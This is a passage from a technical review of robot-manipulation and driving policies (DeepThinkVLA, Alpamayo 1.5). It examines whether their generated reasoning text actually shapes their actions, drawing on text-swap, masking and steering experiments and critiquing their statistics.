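Path errors followed roughly the same pattern. Text reduced the weakest model's average error from 2.23 to 1.95 metres, increased the second model's from 1.75 to 1.87, and left the third's almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that text makes up for weak internal features but hinders the model once those features are good. We would expect this from the invented figures for the two-stage split, since going through words does more harm when the direct route is already reliable.

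*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* found the opposite, with losses for the weakest starting models and gains for the strongest. Strength may mean different things in the two studies. In the driving study, a stronger model has had more training on the task's subject, so it can recognise an exit sign and choose a direction without help. In the manipulation study, a stronger model has better general vision and language skills, and may write better text. Both patterns could be real, but neither supports a general rule that stronger models need less reasoning. The driving result also comes from only three models, and the versions with and without text differ in training as well as at run time.

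### Acting first and explaining afterwards

The same team then trained decide-then-explain models, in which the text can't affect the decision, though learning to write it still changes the network's weights. They trained some models on an equal mixture of both orders, so they could run the same weights in either order. The table gives results for the strongest starting model. Path error is the average distance from the correct route.

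| Trained on | Order at run time | Navigation F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Decision only | 73.49% | 1.82 m |
| Think-then-act | Text first | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Decide-then-explain | Decision first | 74.50% | 1.80 m |
| Mixture of both | Text first | 71.71% | 1.87 m |
| Mixture of both | Decision first | 74.04% | 1.83 m |

Decide-then-explain beat think-then-act by 2.4 points in navigation and by three centimetres in path error. It also beat the model without reasoning, by 1.0 point and two centimetres. Lin and colleagues attribute this second gain to training, since the explanation comes after the decision and so can't help at run time. They report standard deviations of 0.10 points and one centimetre. But with about 5,000 navigation examples in the test, the random choice of examples alone could shift a score by roughly half a point, so the one-point gain is less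 certain than it looks.

When the decision came before the text, c_v rose from 0.25 to 1.27 in navigation, and the share of the network's attention on the image rose from 18% to 30%. The researchers see this as a return to decisions based on perception. Their tables also give c_r as zero, but this follows from the design, since text that doesn't exist yet can't contribute to the decision. They say in the introduction that the measure doesn't apply in such cases.

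They repeated the comparison with a robot arm, training OpenVLA on the LIBERO-90 demonstrations and annotations that Chen and colleagues had used. Think-then-act succeeded in 67.1% of episodes and decide-then-explain in 69.2%. Each figure comes from 900 episodes and has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large. They also discarded episodes in which the robot never moved, without saying how many each policy lost this way. The result is weak evidence that text before the action does harm, but it shows that a policy can do without that text in LIBERO-90, as Chen and colleagues' dropout experiment had found.

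The gain over a policy without reasoning is larger, at 7.2 points, and is a training effect. It is close to the 7.4 points that Chen and colleagues gained with dropout on the same tasks. However, the 62.0% figure for the policy without reasoning comes from another team's earlier work, so differences in training could account for some of the gain.

Acting first also saves time, since the robot can move before writing its explanation, or skip the explanation entirely. The OpenVLA policy's text averages 172 tokens and its action takes seven. Lin and colleagues calculate from these counts that the action could arrive about 26 times sooner. But writing the text afterwards gives up the advantage shown in the correction experiment, because the policy has already chosen its action by the time a person can read the text.

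### What a change in training order leaves open

The advantage of decide-then-explain doesn't show that putting text before the action harms performance, because the two policies also learned different things in training. In think-then-act training on the navigation data, the annotated text before the decision ends with the correct direction, so the network can reduce its error by copying it, and training does little to teach the link from image to decision. In decide-then-explain training, the network must predict the decision from the image and the instruction in every example.

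A model trained to think first could score lower because mistakes in its own text lead it to the wrong decision at run time, or because it learned less during training about how to decide from an image. Lin and colleagues accept that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order at run time.

The paper's introduction announces a useful test, in which a model trained only to reason before deciding has to decide first, without retraining. The paper gives no results for this test in driving or manipulation. The test would also have a weakness, because the model would be working in an order it was never trained on. The paper also announces controls with random or irrelevant text, but gives no results for those either. The nearest substitute is the padding used to compute c_r, but it contains no words, so it can't show whether a fluent passage about another scene would do more harm than meaningless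 tokens.

The models trained on a mixture of both orders come closer to a clean test, because each was trained equally on both and its weights stay the same when the order changes. In navigation, writing the text first lowered the score from 74.04% to 71.71%, a run-time effect of −2.3 points. In the path task, it increased the average error by four centimetres. These figures are the paper's strongest evidence that writing the text first can make the decision worse. Measured with the decision first, training on the mixture changed the navigation score by only about half a point and had no effect in the path task.

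Mixed training also reduced the navigation model's dependence on its text. Its c_r with text first was 0.31, compared with 1.81 for the model trained only to write text first. Yet when they wrote their text, the two models performed almost equally well, scoring 71.71% and 72.14% respectively. This is hard to explain if greater dependence on the text means that the text is more useful.

Lin and colleagues tested two general-purpose models that answer questions about videos. They didn't retrain the models and changed only whether the prompt asked for the answer before or after the reasoning. Answering first was better in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.1 points. But these models don't control movement, so the result is weak evidence about whether a written reasoning step helps a robot arm.

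### Better text changes the result

The same experiments limit this reply. The original driving texts averaged 4.2 irrelevant details per example, and 85% included generic safety advice. Lin and colleagues produced a shorter version that kept the relevant observations and linked them more closely to the decision. With this version, think-then-act reached 73.85% in navigation, up from 72.14% with the original text and slightly above the 73.49% of the model without reasoning.

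In the path task, the improved text reduced the average error to 1.74 metres, lower than both the model without reasoning (1.82) and decide-then-explain (1.80). However, the decide-then-explain model was trained on the original text, and the paper has no version of it trained on the improved text. Such a version might have gained just as much, in which case the benefit would again come from training. The researchers argue that good text is expensive to produce in quantity and that a policy that reads its own text remains vulnerable to errors in it. These are practical reasons for deciding first, even if well-written text does help the robot as it acts.

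The driving tasks also require only one decision or one short route from each scene. Lin and colleagues do not explore longer tasks, where *π0.5* and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* found a benefit from writing. For a turn in a car park, text adds little if it only repeats what the current image makes clear. A robot halfway through packing a bag also has to work out which step comes next, and writing that step down may be worth the extra time.

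## Three tests of the same manipulation policy

Three research groups have altered the reasoning text of the same manipulation policy, DeepThinkVLA, at run time. Their results are easier to compare than those of studies that each use a different network, training text and tasks. DeepThinkVLA's developers found that the text helps when the arm has to move in unfamiliar ways. A second group found that, with the right text, the robot could often succeed despite a wrong instruction. In a third group's tests, the robot did as well with gibberish as with its own reasoning.

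### Text in sequence, actions in parallel

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, started from π0-FAST, a VLA that generates action tokens one after another. Their 2.9-billion-parameter policy first writes its reasoning text, with each token depending on the ones before it. It then fills 70 empty slots in a single pass to produce ten successive movements of seven numbers each. Every slot can attend to the images, the instruction, the reasoning text and all the other slots, so an edit to the text can directly affect the action.

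DeepThinkVLA predicts its action tokens all at once, so without reasoning text it takes about a sixth as long per decision as π0-FAST. With the text it takes 1.4 times as long as π0-FAST, and generating the text accounts for about seven eighths of its decision time. When Yin and colleagues trained π0-FAST on the same reasoning text but still had it generate action tokens one at a time, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 85.5% to 81.3%. They conclude that language and movement interfere with each other when one sequential process has to produce both.

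The training text contains little about how to move. Software marked the moments in each demonstration when the gripper opened or closed. A large vision-language model then described the scene at each of those moments and named the next subgoal. A smaller model, trained on those descriptions, wrote the text for the frames in between. The text for most of the 273,465 annotated LIBERO frames therefore describes where the relevant objects are and which one the robot should handle next.

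After imitation training came reinforcement learning, in which the policy attempts tasks in simulation and training favours whatever led to success. Each attempt i earns a reward R_i for completing the task, plus a small bonus for correctly formatted text. Training compares it with the other attempts in its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If three of four attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage A of about 0.6 and the failure gets −1.7 (ignoring the format bonus). Every token in an attempt, whether text or movement, gets that attempt's advantage. Training therefore reinforces a false sentence in a successful attempt along with the movements that worked. Yin and colleagues hoped that this stage would tie the text to the actions, but a policy can also raise its reward by moving better without using the text it generated.

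Two further tests on ordinary LIBERO separate the training effect from the run-time effect. The team retrained the same design without text, and also ran the full policy with its text masked, replacing the words with an empty pair of reasoning markers.

| | Trained without text | Trained with text, masked at run time | Trained with text, written at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 92.7% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
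| After reinforcement learning | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.0% |

The training effect is 3.7 points after imitation learning and 2.7 after reinforcement learning, while the run-time effect is 0.4 and 0.5 points, respectively. With 50 episodes on each of 40 tasks, each difference has a standard error of 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the training effect is clear and the run-time effect could be zero. These results agree with what Chen and colleagues found on LIBERO-90 with a smaller network. However, a policy that succeeds 96% of the time without its text can't gain much from having it.

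### Masking the text when the arm has to move differently

Yin and colleagues made the tasks harder by imposing a joint limit that was absent from training. The goals stayed the same, but the arm had to reach them with different movements. The researchers expected text to matter more here because behavior learned from the demonstrations would no longer be enough.

| Policy | Text at run time | Ordinary LIBERO | With joint limit | Drop in points |
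|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | None | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Written | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Masked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | Written | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | Masked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

The researchers base their interpretation on the last column. The imitation-only policy lost about as much as π0-FAST, which writes no text, so they call the imitation-only policy's text "fake reasoning" that copies the style of the annotations without influencing the action. After reinforcement learning, the drop shrank to 24.4 points, and masking raised it to 27.7. They infer that reinforcement learning made the text influence the action.

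The first comparison is flawed because π0-FAST ordinarily succeeds 85.5% of the time and DeepThinkVLA 96.8%. Under the joint limit, both drop by about 32 points, which leaves π0-FAST with 63% of its ordinary success rate and DeepThinkVLA with 67%. DeepThinkVLA still succeeds 10.9 points more often. π0-FAST also decodes its actions differently, so it is a poor control for the effect of text. The version of DeepThinkVLA retrained without text would be a better control, but the joint-limit results do not include it.

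The DeepThinkVLA rows do have baselines within 0.6 points of each other, so their drops are comparable. Reinforcement learning reduced the drop by 7.6 points, from 32.0 to 24.4. When the text was masked after this training, the drop was 27.7 points, still 4.3 points smaller than before the training. By this measure, 57% of the improvement remains without the text, and the text accounts for the rest.

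But this compares a masked policy with an unmasked one. The proper baseline is the masked imitation-only policy, whose drop was 35.9 points. Reinforcement learning reduced that drop by 8.2 points, to 27.7, so its whole gain remains when both policies are masked. It also raised the success rate by similar amounts, 7.8 points with the text and 8.3 without it.

Under the joint limit, the text raised the success rate by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning and 3.8 points after. If these rates also come from 2,000 episodes each, both effects are nearly three standard errors from zero, and the difference between them is well within the noise. Text helped on all four suites at both stages. These are run-time effects in the strict sense, and among the few positive ones in the literature. They contradict the claim that the text had no effect after imitation learning alone, and they don't show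 that reinforcement learning made the policy depend more on its text.

Some of the drop might come from the unfamiliar input, as in other tests that switch the text off. On ordinary LIBERO, the empty markers lower the score by at most half a point, which suggests that this effect is small, although it may be larger under harder conditions.

Reinforcement learning had no such benefit on LIBERO-Plus, where the changes mostly affect what the robot sees and how its instruction is worded. Success was 79.0% before reinforcement learning and 79.1% after. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with two-armed tasks and more realistic physics, success rose from 52.5% to 59.3%. The published RoboTwin results don't include a run with the text masked, so the gain could again come entirely from the weights.

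### The right text under a wrong instruction

A policy that still has the correct instruction can often recover the goal without its reasoning text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* removes that option by making the instruction false. It tests the reinforcement-trained DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO's goal suite, where the image does not determine the task. An automated swap replaces each object name that appears on a list of 29 with another name chosen at random from the list. The paper applies this swap to the instruction, the reasoning text, both, or neither, and runs 600 episodes in each condition.

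| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, written from the false instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Text the policy writes from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last condition, the network generated its text from the correct instruction. The software then paired that text with the false instruction, and the network computed the action from both. Success rose from 11.5% to 59.3%. The false instruction had lowered success by 85.8 percentage points, and the text from the correct instruction restored 47.8 of them, or 56%.

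All ten tasks improved. If the inserted text had no effect and each task were equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The gains varied widely. The success rate for turning on the stove rose from 3% to 90%, while the rate for putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 10%.

The researchers registered their predictions before running this condition. They expected the text to carry nearly all the information about which object to handle, so that inserting the right text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the undisturbed policy. The gap was 38.0 points, large enough to falsify the hypothesis under a rule they had fixed in advance. The action depends heavily on the text, but the instruction still misdirects the robot when the text is right.

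The policy succeeded 59.3% of the time with a false instruction and the right text, and 76.5% of the time with the right instruction and a false text. These results suggest that the instruction affects success more than the text does, but they don't establish it. The researchers decided before the run not to test the difference, because ten tasks gave them only a 39% chance of detecting the effect they expected. The swaps were also unequal, because the false instruction kept the same wrong names throughout a task, while the software altered the text afresh at every decision. The wrong names in the text could therefore change during an episode and give the robot no consistent false goal to pursue.

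The 47.8-point recovery is hard to divide because the experiment has no condition with a false instruction and no reasoning text. In the 11.5% condition, the policy read both a false instruction and its own false reasoning. Inserting the right text removed the false reasoning and added correct information at the same time. If the policy would reach 30% with the false instruction alone, 18.5 points of the recovery would come from removing the false reasoning and 29.3 from the content of the right text. The policy might reach 30% because an instruction to "turn on the milk" still contains "turn on", and only the stove in that scene can be turned on.

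The March 2026 version of the paper describes a condition close to an empty-text control for correct instructions. Filler replaced the whole text, and success hardly changed. The October version describes the same condition as adding filler to the text, which would leave the object names in place, so it would not work as a control.

A smaller gap in the method is that, in the two conditions with edited text, the text reaches the network by a different route than in the two where the policy reads its own fresh text. The researchers found that reinserting unaltered text at one moment of one episode barely changed the next movement, but they did not run whole episodes that way.

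### Which words matter, and in which tasks

Before the four-condition experiment, the same researchers had swapped object names in the text on all four LIBERO suites while keeping the instruction correct. Success fell by 19.3 points on the goal suite, but by only 6.2 on the spatial suite, 4.7 on the long tasks and 3.2 on the object suite. The 19.3-point drop differs slightly from the 20.8 points in the table because these figures come from an earlier software set-up.

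The way the suites are built explains the pattern fairly well. Eight of the nine scenes used for the long tasks each appear in only one task, so a policy that recognises the kitchen or living room already knows what to do. In the object suite, the robot always puts something in a basket, and every task has its own scene. The spatial suite also leaves little doubt about what to do, and emptying the plan also did less harm there in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The researchers planned to test the explanation by measuring how far the image determines the goal, but dropped the analysis because their measure hardly varied within a suite. The explanation remains plausible, but it rests on only four numbers.

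Most other edits to the text had little effect. Reversing words such as "left" and "right", or shuffling the sentences, changed the success rate on each suite by no more than about four points. Having a large language model rewrite the text to be plausible but wrong lowered average success by only half a point. The researchers suggest that these rewrites still mentioned the objects in the scene, whereas the mechanical swap removed every correct name. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its text mainly to identify the objects, and its cameras to locate them.

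Even the swap doesn't reliably send the robot after the wrong object, because most names on the list belong to objects that aren't in the scene. In three of five recorded episodes of the stove task with swapped text, the text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was there, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed. Five episodes are too few to establish a pattern, but a swap restricted to objects in the scene might cause a drop considerably larger than 20.8 points.

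### Eight versions of the text, with the instruction left alone

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, kept the instruction correct and changed only the reasoning. They used the same reinforcement-trained DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Plus, where it fails often enough to leave room for improvement. (They also tested a driving policy, which responded more clearly to corrected text.) Each condition in the table covers the same 100 episodes. The last column gives the share of edited decision steps at which the gripper command differed from the original run's.

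| Reasoning text | Success | Change in points (95% interval) | Gripper command differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | | |
| Corrected | 89% | +3 (−2 to 8) | 19.1% |
| Claim about holding the object reversed | 87% | +1 (−4 to 6) | 26.7% |
| Object identity changed | 87% | +1 (−5 to 7) | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | +2 (−3 to 8) | 24.2% |
| Chosen action reversed | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.8% |
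| Gibberish | 90% | +4 (−1 to 9) | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.6% |

None of these results suggests that the policy's own reasoning helped it. If the robot followed its text, changing "grasp" to "release" should have ruined most episodes, yet success was five points higher than with the original text. All seven replacements beat the original, but they were all compared with the same 86% success rate, so if that rate was slightly low by chance, every replacement would look slightly better by comparison. With 100 episodes, a five-point difference is weak evidence that the text does harm, and the experiment could easily miss a benefit as small as the four points that Yin and colleagues measured.

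The gripper column shows that between 19% and 27% of commands changed, so the text does affect the action in some way, but these figures may overstate its influence. Once an edit has moved the arm a little, the robot reaches the object earlier or later than in the original run. Its gripper commands will then differ at many later steps, even if the text has no direct effect on them. Comparing the network's commands under two different texts at the same moment of a run would avoid this problem.

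The changes also had no visible relation to the meaning of the edit. Karnik and colleagues measured how far the gripper travelled toward the object the task required. No edit changed this distance by more than 1.3 millimetres on average, and every interval included zero. Reversing the action chosen in the text altered 18.8% of gripper commands, about as many as deleting the text did and fewer than gibberish did.

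### Steering the text toward the truth

The larger experiment in the same study asked whether a robot does better when its own text becomes more accurate. Karnik's team trained a second network to look at the camera images and the unfinished text and estimate whether the finished text would be correct. When the estimate fell below a threshold, their method adjusted the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens:

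new probability of w ∝ p(w) · exp(10 · [g(w) − average g])

Here p(w) is the policy's probability for token w, and g(w) is the second network's estimate of the log-odds that the text will end up correct if it continues with w. DeepThinkVLA's weights stay the same.

The method made the text more accurate. As judged by a large AI model, correct claims about whether the gripper held an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus went from 78.86% to 78.26%.

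This result is much more precise than the 100-episode comparison. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, a net loss of nine episodes. If the 145 changed outcomes were equally likely to go either way, the net figure would typically differ from zero by about 12, the square root of 145. That gives a 95% interval for the effect on success of about −2.2 to +1.0 percentage points. So for this policy and benchmark, making the text far more accurate about grasping and next actions raised the success rate by at most about one percentage point.

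The policy already named objects correctly 94.4% of the time before steering, and steering did not change that rate significantly. If object names are the part of the text that DeepThinkVLA uses, as the swap experiments indicate, then steering corrected claims that the policy mostly doesn't use, and there were few errors to correct in the names it does use.

### Are the grasp counts a fair measure?

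Karnik and colleagues also checked directly whether the gripper's movements matched the text. Using keywords, they found that 81% of the texts contained an intention to grasp or release something. They then measured the gap between the gripper's fingers over the following ten movements, counting only changes of more than two millimetres.

| After a stated intention, the fingers | Original text | Steered text |
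|---|---|---|
| Moved as stated | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Moved the opposite way | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| Did not move detectably | 76.1% | about 76% |

Timing probably explains most of the 76% of stated intentions that were not followed by finger movement, so the 9% rate is less damning than it sounds. The training text names the same subgoal for the whole stretch between one gripper change and the next. The policy can therefore write "pick up the bowl" at every decision while the arm travels toward the bowl, even though the fingers should close only at the end. An undisturbed episode on LIBERO's goal suite lasts 117 steps on average, or about twelve decisions, and a simple task needs the gripper to close once and open once. Even a policy that followed its text perfectly would move its fingers after only about two decisions in twelve, or 17%. The observed share of stated intentions followed by movement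 is slightly higher, at 24%.

Movements opposite to the stated intention are harder to dismiss. After a stated intention to release or open, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. Some of the closings may be counting errors, because a keyword search could misread the intention. For example, a robot has to close its gripper on the handle to open a drawer, and a sentence about picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate mentions a release that should come later.

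Others are probably real. In one published example, the policy wrote that it was holding a moka pot and should place it on the stove, while its gripper was empty. If the arm then grasps the pot, it contradicts the text but acts correctly. Almost a third of the claims about holding an object were false, so this could happen often. It would be good evidence that the policy relies on its camera images over the text when they disagree about whether it is holding something.

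Correcting the text could by itself explain the rise from 9.0% to 14.0% under steering, so the rise does not show that the text had more influence on the arm. Among decisions followed by finger movement, agreement with the text rose from 38% to 57%, while the total amount of movement stayed the same. Agreement would rise even if every finger movement were identical, because more accurate text is more likely to match what the arm was about to do anyway.

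A fairer count would include only moments when the gripper is around an object or has just carried one to its destination. At each moment, the experimenter would give the network one text that says to grasp and another that says to release, then compare the two commands the network outputs.

### Where the results fit together, and where they don't

The three groups used some of the same edits, so the table compares their results. Each entry is the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the reinforcement-trained policy, except the meaningless-text entry in the first column, which is for the imitation-only policy.

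| Change to the text, instruction correct | Yin and colleagues | *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* | Karnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | −0.5 on LIBERO, −3.8 with joint limit | No clear test | +5 on LIBERO-Plus |
| Made meaningless | −11.7 on LIBERO (−36.6 on the goal suite) | −5.3 on LIBERO (−16.5 on the goal suite) | +4 on LIBERO-Plus |
| Object names changed | Not tested | −8.3 on LIBERO (−19.3 on the goal suite) | +1 on LIBERO-Plus |

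Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what other information the policy had about its goal. In the rescue experiment, the instruction was false and the image fitted ten different tasks, so the inserted text was the only reliable statement of the goal, and success rose by 47.8 points. Karnik's team left the instruction correct, so even perfect text added no information that the robot couldn't get elsewhere. Both findings can be true of one network that combines the instruction, the image and the text.

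The kind of word edited explains more of the difference in results. Reversing spatial words had no effect in either outside study. Karnik's team corrected and reversed claims about the grasp, but the policy can see the grasp through its wrist camera. Only editing object names had a large effect, and only in scenes that allowed several tasks.

The studies also measured different things. A changed gripper command shows that the text had some effect, and a fall in success shows that the effect was harmful, but neither shows that the robot followed the text's meaning. The rescue comes closest to showing that. A random disturbance would rarely lead a robot to complete the right one of ten tasks when its instruction was for something else, so the text must have directed the arm toward the goal it described. When the instruction is correct, the only evidence that the robot follows the text's meaning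 comes from the two episodes with the cream cheese.

The results for meaningless text still disagree. To explain their two findings, Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy uses its text when there is some and otherwise relies on the image and instruction. Random tokens would then do more harm than no text, as they did on the goal suite. But if a quarter of Karnik's 100 episodes came from that suite, a loss of 36.6 points there would lower overall success by about nine points, and the interval for gibberish extends down only to −1. Perhaps few of the episodes were goal tasks, or Karnik's gibberish was easier to ignore than random tokens. The results for changed object names raise the same doubt, since one study's average loss of 8.3 points also lies outside the other's interval of −5 to 7.

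The benefit under the joint limit doesn't fit the pattern either, because the instruction there was correct and the text still added about four points. Yin and colleagues suggest that the text helps the robot recover from mistakes. In one episode they describe, the robot drops a packet of butter, the text restates that the butter belongs in the basket, and the arm goes back for it, whereas π0-FAST repeats the failed motion. If they are right, inserting corrected text under the joint limit should raise success above 72.6%, and text that wrongly reports a successful grasp should lower it. So far, corrected text has been tested only on LIBERO-Plus, where the arm's dynamics stay the same.

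## Driving policies: two studies of one model that disagree

Correcting DeepThinkVLA's text barely changed how often the robot succeeded. In October 2026, Karnik and colleagues reported that the same method made Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy from NVIDIA, keep closer to recorded human routes and have fewer collisions on difficult clips. In *CausalDriveBench*, published a month earlier, Chembu, Rao and colleagues put false reasoning text into the same model, saw no change in its planned path, and concluded that the text is decorative.

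### How the text reaches the steering and the brakes

According to NVIDIA's model card (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 consists of a language model with 8.2 billion parameters and an action head with 2.3 billion. Its design comes from an earlier version, which NVIDIA described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes one sentence, such as "Stop for the stop sign ahead". The action head, or trajectory decoder, then plans about six seconds of driving.

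The decoder attends to the internal states that the language model stored while processing the images, the past motion and the text, in that order, rather than receiving the sentence as words. Like the action head of π0.5, it turns random noise into movements. Its output is 64 pairs of numbers, each giving an acceleration and a curvature for a tenth of a second. The text comes before the trajectory, unlike in the decide-then-explain driving models of Lin and colleagues, and the decoder can use the text but doesn't have to.

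*Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that outputs only trajectories. That figure combines the effects of reasoning in training and at run time. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced version 1.5 in March. This version has a newer language model and went through reinforcement learning. The studies described here tested version 1.5, though NVIDIA's *LLM Info* now lists a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super.

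### Five rationales at a green light

CausalDriveBench consists mostly of 7,285 questions about recorded city traffic, such as whether the car would still have moved off if the light had been red. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions barely correlated with the accuracy of the planned trajectories (−0.1). This compares different models, so it can't show whether the text affects the trajectory within any one of them.

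Chembu and colleagues tested that separately in a single scene, where the car accelerates straight through a green light at an open intersection. They replaced each model's reasoning with five rationales in turn: a warning that a pedestrian was approaching the crosswalk, a statement that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once, and separate instructions to accelerate, turn left and turn right. If the text controlled the trajectory, the five planned paths should have diverged. The researchers repeated the test with the camera images hidden, the past motion hidden, and both hidden. The table shows how far the paths spread in two driving models.

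| Camera images | Past motion | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | No effect | No effect |
| Available | Hidden | No effect | No effect |
| Hidden | Available | Some effect | No effect |
| Hidden | Hidden | Clear effect | No effect |

OpenREAD, a driving model built on Qwen3-VL-8B, followed its text only when it had no images, and most clearly when it had no past motion either. Its text can therefore affect its trajectory, but the images normally override the text. Alpamayo's paths stayed close together in all four conditions. Deleting its text also made no visible difference when the images and past motion were available.

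These are judgements from plots of one scene, with no measured distances. The most surprising result is in the bottom right cell, where the images and past motion were hidden. The inserted sentence was then Alpamayo's only description of the situation, and it still had no effect. The decoder may ignore text, but the same result would appear if the inserted text never reached the states that the decoder reads, and the researchers describe no check that it did. Hiding inputs can also break a model, and two general-purpose models in the same test produced meaningless paths without images.

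It is also unclear which output the plots show. The researchers refer to a "trajectory head", but their prompts elsewhere in the benchmark have Alpamayo write its waypoints as text in JSON format. Waypoints written that way would bypass the decoder, so they would not show whether the decoder uses the reasoning.

Another result in the same paper suggests that words can change Alpamayo's trajectory. The researchers used the prompt to describe a change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and asked for a new trajectory. Alpamayo's path stayed essentially the same in 34% of 1,000 cases and changed suitably in 17%. Some of the other changes may have come from the different time span that many of these prompts covered.

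### Steering the text while the car drives

Karnik and colleagues steered Alpamayo's text the same way they had steered DeepThinkVLA's, using a second network trained to judge driving sentences. Steering only chooses among tokens that already have a high probability under the model, so the steered text stayed close to what Alpamayo might have written without it.

A large AI model judged 75.9% of 730 test sentences correct without steering and 90.0% correct with it. Steering corrected 76% of the wrong sentences and made 6% of the correct ones wrong. A different AI judge also found an improvement from 67.8% to 79.5% on a sample of 100 scenes.

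Karnik's team then let Alpamayo drive through 888 clips in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives. In this closed-loop test, the car carries out each plan, and what it sees next depends on where it went. CausalDriveBench's test was open-loop, meaning each plan was only drawn and compared. The team reported separately on 300 hard clips, where the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the human driver's route. With steering, the collision rate on these clips fell significantly, from 15.33% to 10.67%.

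The table shows counts calculated from the published rates, along with calculated results for the other 588 clips. "Best of four" means Alpamayo wrote four sentences and acted on the one the second network rated highest.

| | Unsteered | Best of four | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, 300 hard clips | 46 | 46 | 32 |
| Collisions, other 588 clips | 98 | 99 | 104 |
| Greatest distance from human route, hard clips (average) | 67.3 m | 61.7 m | 59.6 m |
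| Greatest distance from human route, other clips (average) | 8.0 m | 9.3 m | 9.5 m |

With steering, there were 14 fewer collisions on the hard clips but six more on the rest. The overall fall, from 144 to 136, could easily be chance. The hard clips were chosen by how badly the unsteered car did, and some of those runs went badly through bad luck. Even without steering, a second run would therefore look better on those clips and worse on the rest, and the distances changed in this way. Averaging over all 888 clips avoids this problem. Across them, steering reduced the average greatest distance from 28.0 to 26.4 metres, which is statistically significant. Only the text differed, so it must have had some influence on the driving.

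It is less certain that the text helped by being more accurate. Best-of-four selection raised correctness to 85.9%, achieving about 70% of steering's improvement, but prevented no collisions on the hard clips. Steering also made Alpamayo write about braking far more often, so it may have reduced collisions simply by making the car more cautious.

Reasoning can have that effect in other driving models. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models to write about what would have prevented an accident before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going. In one model, accuracy rose from 22% to 46% on cases that required stopping but fell from 59% to 45% on cases that required keeping speed. The model's attention to the images hardly changed. If steering worked the same way on Alpamayo, the text did influence the car, but needless warnings might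 have worked as well as correct statements.

Karnik's team also didn't run Alpamayo without text, so although the experiment shows that steered text is better than the model's own, it doesn't show whether the model's own text is better than none.

### What the braking statements add up to

To check whether Alpamayo's driving matches its text, Karnik and colleagues searched the text for words such as "stop" and "yield" and measured the car's speed over the next second. On the hard clips, steering raised the number of braking statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed change after those statements went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. The researchers take this as evidence that the car acts on the braking statements.

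Dividing the totals by the number of statements gives a different impression:

- Unsteered: −8.4 / 2,701 = −0.0031 m/s per statement
- Steered: −24.0 / 6,066 = −0.0040 m/s per statement

The average braking statement preceded a loss of three or four millimetres per second, whereas a car that brakes gently loses about one metre per second in a second. The number of statements accounts for two thirds of the increase in the total, since 6,066 statements at the unsteered average loss per statement would have produced −18.9 m/s. The method should also have exaggerated any slowing, because it compared the speed at the time of each statement with the lowest of three later readings.

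If these are true totals, they don't support the researchers' interpretation. Either the car's speed rarely changed after a braking statement, or it sped up about as much as it slowed down. One harmless explanation is that Alpamayo keeps writing "stop" while the car is standing still.

The published figures might instead be averages per clip, although the researchers call them totals. The 300 clips would then average about nine statements and a speed change of −8.4 m/s each without steering, and about 20 statements and −24.0 m/s with it. The car would lose 0.9 m/s after each unsteered statement and 1.2 m/s after each steered one, which is ordinary braking. The share of statements followed by slowing would settle this, but the researchers don't report it. Even a high share wouldn't show that the words caused the braking, because a red light could prompt both the statement and the braking.

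### A third study checks that the text gets through

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber had already tested Alpamayo 1.5 in June, in *VLADriveBench* (2026), with a method that avoids several of these problems. They replaced the model's sentence and recomputed the stored states one token at a time, as if Alpamayo had written the new sentence itself. To check that the procedure itself changed nothing, they took out the model's own sentence and put it back the same way. With the random noise held fixed, the planned trajectory was exactly the same as before.

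They then inserted sentences with the car on an empty city street in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated images. The middle column below shows the average change in the car's planned travel distance over two seconds. The last column shows the change in the distance it actually drove in 5.9 seconds when the sentence was inserted at every step.

| Inserted sentence | Planned distance | Distance driven |
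|---|---|---|
| Road clear, accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.2 m (within noise) |
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | −0.35 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for a stationary car in the lane | −0.39 m | −20.1 m |

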